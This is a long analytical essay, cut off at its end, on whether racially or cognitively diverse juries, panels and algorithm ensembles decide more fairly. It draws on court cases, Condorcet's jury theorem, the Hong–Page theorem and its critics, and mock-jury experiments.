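# Does a diverse group decide more fairly? Evidence from juries, courts and committees, and its bearing on combined algorithms

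## What the claim is, and what counts as a fairer decision

Justice Thurgood Marshall clearly stated the claim that a diverse group decides more fairly than a uniform one in his opinion in *Peters v. Kiff* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1972). He argued that when a state keeps any large and identifiable part of the community off its juries, the jury room loses "varieties of human experience" whose range is unknown. He thought this did harm even if the excluded people would not have voted as a bloc, because the jury lost "a perspective on human events that may have unsuspected importance" in any case. People now make similar claims about panels of judges, hiring committees, city councils, and ensembles, which are sets of algorithms whose outputs a program combines into one decision.

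Peters, who brought the case, was a white man convicted of burglary by a jury in Muscogee County, Georgia, and sentenced to ten years in prison. County officials compiled the jury lists from tax records that the law required to be separated by race, and Black people made up a much smaller share of the lists than of the county's population. Because Peters was white, Marshall could not rely on the usual worry that a jury without Black members will treat a Black defendant harshly. He had to argue more broadly that exclusion damages a jury's judgment even where race seems to have nothing to do with the case.

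Peters won, but only two other Justices joined Marshall's opinion. Three more voted for the same result on a narrower ground, an 1875 federal law against excluding jurors by race. Marshall conceded that proof of harm, or of its absence, was "virtually impossible to adduce", because nobody can tell which jury a lawful procedure would have produced or how that jury would have voted. He thought the defendant should have the benefit of that doubt. Chief Justice Warren Burger, dissenting with two colleagues, agreed that hearing all voices enriches a jury. But he denied that this had much to do with whether a prejudiced tribunal had convicted Peters, and he objected that Marshall was making a rule without "tentative, fragmentary, or any other kind of empirical data." Burger added that Georgia could at that time have tried Peters before a single judge, and he assumed that nobody would then have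 faulted the judge for failing to embody every variety of human experience.

Marshall and Burger were arguing over two claims that are easy to confuse. The weak claim is that a mixed group decides differently from a uniform one, and the strong claim is that it decides more fairly. A researcher can test the weak claim by counting decisions, but testing the strong claim also requires a standard to judge them by. Suppose that uniform juries convict 70 of every 100 defendants and mixed juries convict 60. The change is a gain if the ten who now go free were innocent and a loss if they were guilty, but the count of convictions is the same in both cases. The strong claim can also be true when the weak one is false, since a mixed jury might reach the same verdict as a uniform one after a better discussion.

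### Four meanings of "fairer"

The easiest standard to apply is a smaller outcome gap, the difference between two social groups in how often they receive a given decision. If a court convicts 70 percent of the defendants from one group and 60 percent from another, the outcome gap is ten percentage points. Calculating it requires only the verdicts and the defendants' group membership. But the evidence may be stronger in one group's cases than in the other's, so neither a gap nor its absence shows whether the court treated defendants alike.

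The error-rate gap is the difference between two social groups in how often the deciding group gets their cases wrong. A smaller gap is closer to what most people mean by equal treatment. But calculating it requires knowing the right answers, which are usually unknown in a criminal trial.

A third standard is how the group reached its decision: how much of the evidence the members discussed, how many factual mistakes they made, and whether they took up or avoided awkward subjects. In *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, the psychologist Samuel Sommers recorded this separately from the verdict in an experiment with mock juries, groups of people who deliberate on a case for research. In real trials, only the jurors are allowed in the jury room while they deliberate.

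Finally, a decision may be fairer in the sense that the people it affects accept it as fair, including the defendant, the victim, the wider public and people the state excluded from juries. Marshall also relied on this when he wrote that discriminatory selection creates "the appearance of bias" and increases the risk of actual bias. He cited an 1880 ruling that exclusion brands the excluded as inferior. Sommers notes that the legal case for representative juries rests mainly on the rights of defendants and jurors and on the perceived legitimacy of the system. The claim that mixed juries decide better is an additional argument. Acceptance can rise even if no decision changes, and people can accept a wrong decision.

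A group can improve on one of these standards while getting worse on another. Suppose a panel of town residents rules on 200 claims for a disability allowance, 100 from town residents and 100 from rural residents. Under the rules, 60 of the town claims and 40 of the rural claims are valid. In both groups, the panel refuses a tenth of the valid claims and grants a tenth of the invalid ones, so it grants 58 town claims (54 valid, 4 invalid) and 42 rural claims (36 valid, 6 invalid). Some rural members then replace some of the town members. The new panel handles town claims exactly as before but is more lenient with rural claimants, granting all 40 of their valid claims and 16 of their 60 invalid ones.

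| | Town claims granted | Rural claims granted | Outcome gap | Town errors | Rural errors | Error-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town-only panel | 58 | 42 | 16 points | 10 | 10 | 0 points |
| Mixed panel | 58 | 56 | 2 points | 10 | 16 | 6 points |

The mixed panel has a much smaller outcome gap but a larger error-rate gap, and it makes 26 mistakes in total, up from 20. A panel that made no mistakes would grant 60 town claims and 40 rural ones, an outcome gap of 20 points, which is wider than either real panel's.

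Rural residents might still reasonably prefer the mixed panel. The old panel turned away four rural people with valid claims, while the new one turns away none, and its only rural errors are grants it should have refused. Many people think it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one, so in a criminal court a similar shift toward leniency could count as progress even though the error-rate gap grew. It therefore matters which kind of error a study counts. A more basic objection is that the allowance rules may themselves be unfair to rural applicants, in which case whether a claim is "valid" under those rules is a poor test of a fair decision.

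### Who the members are and how they think

"Diverse" also has two meanings. Identity diversity is variety in members' race, gender or similar social category. Cognitive diversity is variety in their knowledge, assumptions or methods, whatever their social category. Marshall argues from identity to cognition when he says that a jury loses a perspective if a racial group is kept out.

On average that is plausible. Sommers gives the example of racial profiling by the police, which Black jurors are more likely to have experienced and so, presumably, to bring up. For any particular group, though, the link is weak. Two jurors of different races who grew up on the same street and went into the same trade may read the evidence in the same way, while two white jurors, one a retired police officer and the other a former prisoner, may agree about very little. Marshall quoted a 1946 ruling on women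 jurors, according to which excluding one sex from the courtroom "may not in a given case make an iota of difference," although something is still lost. The way a group picks its members can weaken the link further, for example if a hiring committee recruits people of every background who all trained in the same department.

Identity can also matter where members think alike, because other people respond to who is in the room. That is one reason to ask how group composition (who the members are, and in what proportions) could affect a decision at all. There are four main channels:

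- Different votes. New members may favour a different decision from the start, and their votes change the count.
- Different information. New members may know or notice things that the others do not, and may change the others' minds by speaking up.
- Changed conduct of majority members. People who would have sat on the group anyway may prepare more carefully in mixed company, or keep a prejudice to themselves.
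- Changed conduct of outsiders. Lawyers, applicants and others who deal with the group may anticipate its reactions, as when a prosecutor who expects a sceptical jury offers a better plea bargain.

Members that never communicate, such as algorithms run separately in an ensemble, can still vote differently, and outsiders can still adjust to them. But the members cannot learn from each other or behave better because another member is watching.

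### How an American jury comes together

Much of the research on these channels is about US juries, and what a study can establish often depends on which stage of jury selection it covers.

According to U.S. Courts' guide for journalists, each federal court keeps a "jury wheel," once a revolving drum and now a database of randomly drawn names, with each county represented in proportion to its registered voters. Voter lists are the basic source, but courts add others, such as lists of licensed drivers, when voter lists don't yield a representative cross section of the community, as U.S. Courts' *Juror Selection Process* explains. The court sends a questionnaire to the people it draws and summons some of those who qualify. When a trial needs a jury, the court takes a group of them, called the jury pool, to the courtroom.

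In the next step, called *voir dire*, the judge, the lawyers or both ask the people in the pool about their backgrounds and possible biases. A lawyer who thinks someone cannot be impartial may challenge that person "for cause," and the judge rules on the challenge. Each side also has a fixed number of peremptory challenges, which it can use to remove a person without giving a reason. The federal rule, in OpenJurist's *18 USC Appendix Rule 24*, gives each side 20 when the government seeks the death penalty. In other felony cases the government has six and the defence ten, and in misdemeanor cases each side has three.

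Those numbers are large relative to the pool. Judge Brady of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana generally calls 35 to 40 people to seat twelve jurors and two alternates, and each side gets one extra challenge for the alternates. The lawyers can then remove up to 18 people without giving a reason, roughly half the pool. If five people in a pool of forty were Black, the government could remove them all with its six ordinary challenges.

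Since *Batson v. Kentucky* in 1986, the Constitution has barred lawyers from using peremptory challenges to exclude jurors by race, and the rule now covers ethnicity and gender too. A party who suspects such exclusion can object. In 1991 the Supreme Court let defendants object whatever their own race, much as *Peters* had done for the jury lists, and in 1992 it applied the ban to the defence as well. But a lawyer can usually find some other reason for a challenge, and courts still hear such disputes. The Charlotte Post's *Supreme Court ruling a win for colorblind jury selection* (2026) covered a 5–4 decision in a Mississippi case about racial discrimination in jury selection.

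Chance plays a large part in who is drawn for the jury pool on a given day, but who ends up on the jury depends on the lawyers' challenges, which they make with the case in mind. If juries with Black members convict less often, the reason may be their composition, or such juries may tend to sit in cases where the prosecution was weaker to begin with. A study of Florida juries avoids much of this problem by comparing jury pools. Lawyers who remove everyone with a strong opinion may also leave a jury that has identity diversity but little cognitive diversity, because its members are mixed by race but fairly uniform in outlook.

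The decision rule, or how votes become a decision, determines how much power a minority of jurors has. Federal criminal juries must be unanimous to convict or acquit, so a single holdout can block a conviction but cannot secure an acquittal. If the jury reports a deadlock, the judge may urge jurors to reconsider their own and each other's positions, and may declare a mistrial if they still cannot agree.

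For most of the twentieth century, two states, Louisiana and Oregon, allowed convictions without unanimity. The U.S. Supreme Court ended this for serious offences in *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020) and described how the practice began. Louisiana adopted it at a constitutional convention in 1898, when courts would have struck down the open exclusion of Black jurors. The delegates wanted a rule that never mentioned race but would, in words the Court quoted, "ensure that African-American juror service would be meaningless." Under the version of the rule that sent Evangelisto Ramos to prison for life, ten of twelve votes were enough to convict. A racially mixed jury with two Black members could therefore convict on the votes of its white jurors alone, even if both Black jurors objected.

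Something close to that happened to Thedrick Edwards, a Black man whom a non-unanimous Louisiana jury convicted in 2007. The only Black juror had voted to acquit him on every count. Edwards, who was serving a life sentence, asked for the new rule to be applied to his case, but the Supreme Court refused in 2021 by six votes to three. The Defender Services Office (2021) reported that *Ramos* does not apply retroactively when prisoners challenge their convictions in federal court after their ordinary appeals have ended, and that the decision affected well over a thousand cases.

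## Mathematical models of combined judgments

The decision rule determined how much Louisiana's Black jurors could achieve, and part of its effect is arithmetic. If we assume a probability that each member will vote a certain way, we can calculate the probability of each group decision. The calculation shows which hoped-for benefits of mixed groups follow from the mathematics and which need evidence about people, but it can't show that real jurors behave as assumed.

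### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published the oldest of these models in 1785. In it, a group chooses between two options, one of which is correct, by majority vote. Condorcet assumed that each member has the same probability, above one half, of voting correctly. He also assumed that the votes are independent, meaning that knowing one member is right gives no clue about whether another is. Under these assumptions, as the size of the group increases from one odd number to the next, the majority becomes more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches certainty.

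If each member of a group is right 60 percent of the time, a majority vote is right 68 percent of the time with five members, 75 percent with eleven, and about 98 percent with 101. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth, where more tosses make a correct majority more likely. But if each member is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority vote of 101 members is right about 2 percent of the time.

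Members need not be equally competent. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), in a review of later theorems, notes that in large groups it is enough for average competence to exceed one half, given independence and some mild conditions. Unequal competence can even help. A group with three members who are always right and two who are always wrong has an average competence of 60 percent, but its majority is always right. *More, better or different?* (2024) warns against crediting such results to variety, since the highly competent members produce them. For the same reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates diversity from differences in competence. Two people can be right equally often for different reasons, and jury theorems represent that kind of diversity as independence between their votes.

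### When members err together

Independence is a demanding assumption, and a secret ballot does not guarantee it. Jurors who never talk to each other still hear the same witnesses, and they may share the same concepts and sit in the same hot courtroom. If a witness lies convincingly, most of them will make the same mistake. In the version of the theorem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as most plausible, these shared circumstances limit how accurate even a very large group can be. If the evidence misleads people in one case out of ten and points the right way in the rest, the majority will be right at most 90 percent of the time, however many jurors there are.

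A standard way to model correlated errors is to add an "opinion leader," whose judgment each voter copies with some probability. Suppose the leader and the voters are each right 60 percent of the time on their own. If voters copy the leader one time in ten, each voter is right with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 when the leader is wrong, so the majority in a huge electorate is still right. If they copy one time in five, that probability falls to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the majority is wrong whenever the leader is, and millions of voters are only as reliable as one. The threshold between these two outcomes is copying one time in six.

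*When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability* (Karge, 2025) builds on an earlier extension of this model to many options. It defines a more diverse group as one whose members copy the leader less, so the effects of diversity and competence can be compared. If a group's members favour the correct option by a margin of 40 percentage points and copy the leader 10 percent of the time, Karge's formula implies that cutting the copying by about 6.4 points raises the group's guaranteed minimum accuracy as much as widening the margin by 10 points. The group's actual accuracy may be well above that minimum.

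Majority voting matters most for fairness when members do well on one social group's cases and badly on another's. Suppose that five panel members are each right in 80 percent of cases about town residents but in only 45 percent of cases about rural residents, and that their votes are independent within each kind of case. A majority vote is then right in 94.2 percent of town cases and 40.7 percent of rural ones. If the caseload is split evenly, voting raises overall accuracy from 62.5 to about 67.5 percent but also widens the gap in error rates from 35 to 53.5 percentage points.

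### Error, spread and shared bias

Many groups produce a number, such as a damages award or a risk score, and can average their members' estimates. A simple identity then connects the group's error to its members' disagreement. Call the true value *y*, member *i*'s estimate *xᵢ* and the group's average *m*. Each member's error is the member's distance from the average plus the average's distance from the truth, so its square is

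(*xᵢ* − *y*)² = (*xᵢ* − *m*)² + (*m* − *y*)² + 2(*xᵢ* − *m*)(*m* − *y*)

Now average this over all members. The distances from the mean, *xᵢ* − *m*, add up to zero, so the last term disappears. Rearranging what remains gives

(*m* − *y*)² = average of (*xᵢ* − *y*)² − average of (*xᵢ* − *m*)²

The squared error of a group's average estimate equals its members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. Since variance is never negative, the group's average is at least as accurate, by this measure, as its members are on average.

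Suppose three assessors estimate the lost earnings of an injured man and an injured woman, who each lost $50,000. The assessors' estimates differ from one another by the same amounts for both claims, but each assessor puts the woman's loss $10,000 below the man's.

| Claimant | Estimates ($ thousands) | Group's average | Members' average squared error | Spread | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
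| Man | 44, 50, 56 | 50 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Woman | 34, 40, 46 | 40 | 124 | 24 | 100 |

Averaging reduces the squared error by 24 in both rows but still leaves the woman $10,000 short. The spread does not depend on the true value, so a shared bias does not change it. A group can therefore disagree strongly and still treat one claimant worse than another.

Adding disagreement for its own sake doesn't help either. If the third assessor had valued the man's loss at 86 instead of 56, the spread would have risen from 24 to 344, but the group's squared error would have risen from 0 to 100, because that assessor's own error grew even more. In *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) likewise argue that designers of combined algorithms should balance diversity against the members' other sources of error rather than maximise it. They trace the identity to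 a 1994 paper by Krogh and Vedelsby and complain that people often wrongly cite it as the reason all ensembles work. The identity holds in this form only for squared error and simple averaging. With majority votes, whether disagreement helps depends on what the right answer is.

Wood and colleagues also show that if members' biases differ, the group's bias is smaller than the average of theirs. Had one assessor overvalued the woman's claim by $20,000 while the other two each undervalued it by $10,000, the three errors would have cancelled. If all the members are of one kind and share a bias, the group has that bias in full.

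### Five members and a borderline defendant

The same reasoning applies to verdicts, except that a majority vote can magnify a lean as well as preserve it. Imagine a panel of five who vote independently on a case so finely balanced that each would convict a white defendant with probability 0.5. The majority then convicts that defendant with probability 0.5 too. Suppose each member would convict a Black defendant, on comparable evidence, with probability 0.6. The chance of at least three votes to convict is

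10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

A 10-point outcome gap in each member's votes becomes an 18-point gap in the panel's decisions because majority voting amplifies a shared bias, as Condorcet's theorem implies. With eleven such members, the gap would be 25 points.

Replacing two of the five with unbiased members, who convict either defendant with probability 0.5, gives a gap of about 11 points. The three original members cast three, two or one votes to convict the Black defendant with probabilities 0.216, 0.432 and 0.288. A majority then requires no votes from the new members in the first case, at least one in the second (probability 0.75) and both in the third (probability 0.25). The probability of conviction is therefore 0.216 + 0.324 + 0.072 = 0.612. If the two new members instead have the opposite bias and convict the Black defendant with probability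 0.4, the same calculation gives 0.539, and the gap falls to about 4 points.

The panel could also pick one member at random to decide. This only averages the members' leanings, so it never magnifies them. The table compares the outcome gap under both rules and under a third rule that requires all five votes to convict.

| Panel | One member by lot | Majority | All five must vote to convict |
|---|---|---|---|
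| Five biased members | 10 points | 18.3 points | 4.7 points |
| Three biased, two unbiased | 6 points | 11.2 points | 2.3 points |
| Three biased, two leaning the other way | 2 points | 3.9 points | 0.3 points |

In every row the majority gap is a little under twice the gap under the lot. Near the borderline, the gap depends on the panel's average lean, and variety itself adds almost nothing. A panel of five people who each leaned against the Black defendant by 2 points would produce a majority gap of 3.7 points, nearly the same as that of the panel in the bottom row. Reducing everyone's bias would therefore narrow the gap as much as balancing one bias with another. However, the lot also gives up the accuracy that majority voting gains, by Condorcet's theorem, when members are competent and independent.

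The gap nearly doubles only when the case is close and the members vote independently. If stronger evidence led each member to convict the white defendant with probability 0.8 and the Black defendant with probability 0.9, a majority vote of five would shrink the 10-point gap to about 5 points. If the five biased members always voted alike, the gap in the borderline case would stay at 10 points.

A unanimity rule lets any one member block a conviction. The gaps in the last column are small mainly because convictions are rare. Five biased members convict the white defendant with probability 0.03 and the Black defendant with probability 0.08. The Black defendant is 2.5 times as likely to be convicted as the white defendant, compared with 1.4 times under majority rule. Replacing two of the five with members who lean the other way lowers the ratio from 2.5 to 1.1. If acquittal must also be unanimous,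 a biased member can block that too, and the original panel would deadlock over the white defendant on 94 percent of first votes. These calculations don't cover the deliberation that would follow in a real jury.

### Hong and Page's theorem

Lu Hong and Scott Page developed the best-known model of people who build on each other's ideas. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), they argued that a randomly chosen team can beat a team of the best individual performers, because the best performers tend to resemble one another. Page made a business case for diverse workforces on similar grounds in *Making the Difference*. Supporters have cited the 2004 result in debates about university requirements and in a brief to the Supreme Court on the armed forces.

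Hong and Page imagine a pool of problem solvers searching a finite set of possible solutions. Their theorem needs all of the following conditions, some of which later writers had to spell out:

- Everyone ranks the solutions in the same way, without ties, and one solution is best.
- From any starting point, a solver either moves to a better solution or stays put, and trying again achieves nothing more.
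- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- Wherever the search stands, short of the best solution, someone in the pool can improve on it.
- One solver has the highest average performance.
- Team members take turns until nobody can improve the result.
- The pool contains unlimited identical copies of every solver.

It then follows, with probability one, that for some team sizes a random team outperforms a team of the same size made up of the best performers from a larger random draw.

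Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives a small example with four solutions, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, worth 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. The best solver can move from *a* to *b* and from *c* to *d* but gets stuck at *b*, and averages 3/4 over the four starting points. A weaker solver can only move from *b* to *c*, and averages 11/16. If they start at *a*, the best solver moves to *b*, the weaker one moves to *c*, and the best solver finishes at *d*. Together they reach *d* from any starting point, while any number of copies of the best solver would remain stuck at *b*.

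Hong and Page relied mainly on a computer simulation, which Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). Each solver uses three fixed step lengths to look for higher points on a ring of 2,000 points with random heights between 1 and 100. Teams of nine random solvers reached an average height of 94.82, compared with 92.53 for the nine best individuals, and the random team did better in 97.6 percent of 1,000 runs.

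In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both the theorem and the simulation. The theorem as published was false because Hong and Page had not ruled out ties, so solvers could move back and forth between two equally good solutions without getting closer to the best. She called the corrected theorem trivial because its conditions already guarantee that the whole pool always succeeds and that the best solver alone sometimes fails. This is hard to see because the theorem allows unlimited copies of each solver. Suppose the pool has six different solvers and you pick fifty by throwing a die. You will almost certainly get all six. If you throw the die 10,000 times and keep the fifty best, you will almost certainly get fifty copies of one solver. Employers do not choose staff this way. Thompson also found that teams built to be as diverse as possible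 did worse in the simulation than a typical random team, so she attributed the simulation's result to randomness.

Defenders have answered some of these criticisms. According to Grim and colleagues, Page showed in a 2015 reply that the missing condition is easy to supply, and Daniel Kuehn argued in 2017 that Thompson's other objections do little to undermine political theorists' use of the result. They add that some diverse teams regularly beat random ones, contrary to Thompson's claim about randomness. But their own work also limits the result. On a fully random landscape, success on one problem does not predict success on the next, so the "best" solvers are merely lucky. When Grim and colleagues made neighbouring points similar in height, so that skill carried over between problems, teams of experts typically won.

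Romaniega raised further objections to the theorem. Hong and Page were also wrong to state that distinct values guarantee a single best solver, and the theorem can fail when two solvers tie. Its conditions imply that a large enough random team always includes the best solver and always agrees unanimously on the right answer, which is hard to believe of any real group. They also imply that a hundred copies of a brilliant mathematician would achieve no more than one. Under assumptions that Romaniega considers more realistic, ability beats diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated the models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when.

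Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, concedes that the theorem does not literally apply in realistic cases. But its idea that one person can carry on where another is stuck probably survives. Barrett defends this "baton-passing" and thinks it can also help people who bargain without sharing values.

The theorem doesn't address fairness. The diversity in it is cognitive, and its conditions don't mention race or gender. It also assumes that the solvers agree from the start about which outcomes are better. If they all undervalued outcomes that are good for one social group, a diverse team would only be more efficient at finding the solution that their biased ranking puts first. Its condition that nobody ever makes the result worse excludes the prejudiced juror who talks the others into a bad verdict.

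A more direct obstacle for juries is that a choice between two options can never satisfy the theorem's conditions, as *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (2015) shows. The conditions require that someone in the pool can move from the worse option to the better one, but also that no one finds the better option from every starting point. With only two options, anyone who meets the first requirement violates the second. In the simulations of two-option choices in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, diversity won under some conditions and ability under others.

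### From first votes to a verdict

Many researchers model how a jury gets from disagreement to a verdict using social decision schemes, which the psychologist J. H. Davis introduced in 1973. A scheme is a table that gives the probability of each verdict for every possible first split of votes. Researchers predict how often a jury convicts by multiplying the chance of each first split by the chance that it ends in conviction, then adding up the results.

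Majority rule, drawing lots and the one-vote veto are simple schemes. The last column below shows an invented scheme for a five-member jury that must reach a unanimous verdict and deliberates until it does or gives up. Large majorities usually persuade the remaining jurors, and close splits can go either way.

| First votes to convict | Majority | Lot | Veto, no discussion | Discussion (invented) |
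|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 80% | 0% | 90% |
| 3 | 100% | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| 2 | 0% | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| 1 | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Under the discussion scheme, the five biased members above convict a white defendant 42 percent of the time and a Black defendant 56 percent of the time, a gap of about 14 points. Two unbiased members reduce the gap to about 9 points, and two who lean the other way reduce it to about 3. Each juror formally has a veto, but most lone dissenters give in under this scheme, so the gaps are closer to those under majority rule than to those under a veto without discussion.

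Researchers can estimate a real scheme by recording jurors' first votes and then their verdicts. A basic scheme, however, uses only the number of votes on each side. It gives a three-to-two split the same chance of each verdict whoever the two dissenters are, so it leaves out any influence deficit, which mock-jury experiments can test for. If the majority takes some members' objections less seriously than others', adding those members will narrow the gap by less than the table predicts.

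## Mock-jury experiments on racial composition

In a mock-jury experiment, researchers decide who sits together, record each member's vote before deliberation and film the discussion. They can also show every jury the same trial, so any difference between mixed and all-white juries cannot be due to the strength of the evidence.

Early experiments of this kind were small. Sommers describes one from 1979, in which J. L. Bernard showed ten juries of college students a trial with either a white or a Black defendant. The only jury to convict unanimously was also the only all-white jury that saw the Black defendant. This is suggestive, but it is a single verdict. In 1995 Norbert Kerr and colleagues, who did not study deliberation, found that merely expecting to serve on a racially mixed jury could change how people judged a case. *Racial Interactions*, which uses data from actual trials, cites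 Kerr's work for two opposite tendencies. Jurors may be lenient towards a defendant who resembles them, or they may be especially harsh, as if the defendant had disgraced their group. Adding jurors of the defendant's race therefore does not necessarily help the defendant.

### Mixed and all-white juries in Michigan

Sommers published the best-known experiment in 2006. It involved 200 people eligible for jury service, 121 of them on jury duty at a courthouse in Washtenaw County, Michigan, and the rest recruited through newspaper advertisements. They formed 29 juries of six. Fifteen juries had four white and two Black members, and fourteen were all white. Most juries also had a white alternate, who voted privately but left before the deliberation. Sommers put two Black members on each mixed jury because a lone dissenter gives in to group pressure more easily.

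All the jurors watched a 30-minute summary of the trial of a Black man charged with sexual assault. Neither of the two white victims could identify the attacker's face, though one described a scar like the defendant's. Semen and hair from the scene were consistent with the defendant's but not definitive matches. Before the video, half the juries answered general questions about violent crime, and the other half answered questions about racism in the legal system and their own prejudices. Each jury sat around one table from the start, so jurors knew who else was on their jury when they privately recorded a first vote.

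| | Voted guilty before discussion | Average estimate that the defendant did it | New case facts raised per person | Factual errors per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black members of mixed juries | 23.3% | 54% | 4.7 | 0.6 |
| White members of mixed juries | 33.8% | 61% | 5.3 | 0.7 |
| Members of all-white juries | 50.5% | 69% | 4.3 | 1.2 |

Before discussing the case, white members of mixed juries were much less likely to vote guilty than white people on all-white juries. Among mixed-jury members of both races, 30.7 percent voted guilty, about 20 points less than on all-white juries. If the white members of mixed juries had voted like those on all-white juries, the difference would have been only about 8 points. The other 12 points came from white people voting differently on mixed juries.

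The questionnaire's few questions about racism also had a sizeable effect on first votes. Among people who had answered them, 34.4 percent voted guilty, compared with 47.1 percent of the others. This effect was about two-thirds as large as that of the change in composition, and Sommers found no sign that it depended on who was on the jury.

Mixed juries then had better discussions. They mentioned an average of 30.5 facts from a checklist of 46 about the case, compared with 25.9 for all-white juries. They made fewer factual errors (4.1 compared with 7.3) and left fewer uncorrected, even though they tended to talk for longer (51 minutes compared with 39). White members of the mixed juries accounted for more than four-fifths of the additional facts and about three-fifths of the reduction in errors.

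Black members did contribute in the way Justice Marshall expected, by raising race-related topics more often than members of all-white juries did. Their presence may also have made such topics easier to discuss. In all five all-white juries where racism came up, somebody objected that it was irrelevant. This happened in only two of the nine mixed juries where it came up.

These results concern the discussion and the first votes. Only one of the 29 juries, an all-white one, reached a guilty verdict, so Sommers could not compare verdicts. According to the paper's table, eight mixed juries acquitted and seven were still divided after an hour, while nine all-white juries acquitted and four were divided. The paper's text counts one fewer acquittal and one more divided jury. Acquittals were no more common among the mixed juries, despite the 20-point difference in first votes.

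The experiment also could not measure an outcome gap, because there was no white defendant. The mixed juries might have been more lenient towards anyone, which would have left the gap between Black and white defendants unchanged. Nor do fewer guilty votes show that the mixed juries were more accurate. The video came from a real case in Georgia, broadcast on Court TV as "A rapist on trial". If the real defendant was guilty, the mixed juries' first votes were further from the truth, although people who saw only half an hour of evidence could still reasonably have doubted the defendant's guilt. The reduction in factual errors is better evidence of improved judgment than the reduction in guilty votes.

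Sommers suspects that white people were more careful in mixed juries because the racial mix reminded them to guard against prejudice. *Racially Diverse Juries Promote Self-Monitoring Efforts During Jury Deliberation* (Stevenson, Lytle and colleagues, 2017) likewise starts from evidence that people who fear appearing prejudiced watch their own behaviour more closely. But Sommers did not measure anyone's motives, and he acknowledges that a wish to fit in or to be liked could have had the same effect. Experiments outside juries test these motives more directly.

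### White defendants and weak evidence

In *Jurors' cognitive depletion and performance during jury deliberation*, Peter-Hagene (2019) added a white defendant, which Sommers's design lacked. Each six-person jury included two confederates, who posed as jurors but worked for the researcher. Both confederates were Black in some juries and white in others. The real jurors were all white, so any change in their behaviour between the two kinds of jury was a response to the jury's racial composition.

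When the defendant was Black, jurors in mixed juries discussed more case facts than jurors in all-white ones. When the defendant was white, composition made no significant difference, which could mean a smaller effect or none. All-white juries also discussed more facts about a white defendant's case than about a Black defendant's, while mixed juries showed no significant difference between the two. This is evidence of fairer procedure, as the opening section defines it, because mixed juries gave the two defendants more equal attention. Peter-Hagene also found that jurors were more mentally tired after deliberating in mixed juries, but their tiredness was unrelated to how well they did.

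The verdicts are harder to fit into the usual argument for mixed juries. Jurors were less likely to convict the Black defendant than the white one, both before and after discussion, and the jury's racial composition did not change this gap.

*Race, witness credibility, and jury deliberation in a simulated drug trafficking trial* (2021) found a gap in the same direction with 822 people in 144 juries. The researchers had expected bias against the Black defendant, but the odds that a juror would vote to convict before deliberation were 1.54 times as high when the defendant was white. After deliberation, the odds of a guilty verdict from a jury were 2.91 times as high. If half of the jurors and half of the juries would convict the Black defendant, these ratios mean that about 61 percent of jurors and 74 percent of juries would convict the white one. Deliberation seems to have magnified a leaning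 that many members shared, much as majority voting does in the calculations above.

The lean may have arisen because jurors found the government's witnesses less credible when the defendant was Black, or because they noticed race and tried not to seem prejudiced. In earlier work with Phoebe Ellsworth, Sommers found that white mock jurors were harsher on Black defendants mainly when nothing in the trial drew attention to race. The drug-trafficking study also found that jurors' own race predicted their verdicts, but not how they responded to the defendant's race. The study is weaker evidence about jury composition, which the researchers did not systematically vary.

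None of these experiments could show whether mixed juries are more often right. Amanda Bergold and Margaret Kovera came closer to testing this in a 2022 paper, which Bergold summarised for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. In their first study, 433 Black and white community members watched a mock trial and deliberated in juries of four to seven. Some saw a strong case against the defendant and others a weak one. A jury that judges well should convict more often when the case is strong, so researchers can assess verdicts without knowing whether the defendant is guilty.

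Mixed juries were no better at matching their verdicts to the strength of the evidence, but both kinds of jury did this well, which left little room for improvement. Mixed juries did reason at a higher level, according to a coding of every statement in the deliberations. A remark that the defendant had "resisted going out", for example, counted as relevant but basic, because the speaker drew no inference from it. Pointing out an inconsistency in the defence's account of a stabbing counted as advanced reasoning. In the dissertation behind the paper, *Diversity's Impact on the Quality of Deliberations*, Bergold (2017) reports that both minority and majority members contributed more high-quality statements in mixed juries.

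The second study used a temporary difference in status instead of race. A game with Monopoly money made some of 329 students feel richer and more powerful than the rest. Juries that mixed the two groups again reasoned at a higher level than juries drawn from only one. Long experience of wealth or poverty cannot explain this result, because the game had only just created the difference in status, and fear of appearing racist is a less obvious explanation than it was for Sommers's juries. Perhaps people prepare better arguments whenever they expect their listeners to see things differently. The mixed juries were also more likely to acquit than juries made up only of the poorer, less powerful students, but Bergold did not find that mixing made jurors more sensitive to the strength of the case.

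### Punishing corporations

The largest experiment concerned civil cases. In *The Effects of Racial Diversity in Citizen Decision-Making Bodies*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and colleagues (2024) analysed data that other researchers had collected in Phoenix, Arizona, between 1999 and 2001. The 2,694 participants formed 449 six-person juries that had to decide on punitive damages, money that a company pays as punishment on top of compensating the person it harmed. Each jury considered one of fifteen cases based on real lawsuits. In one, a train hit a woman who had driven around a railway company's lowered crossing gates, and in another a baldness cure damaged a man's skin. The juries were told that the company was liable but not the injured person's race.

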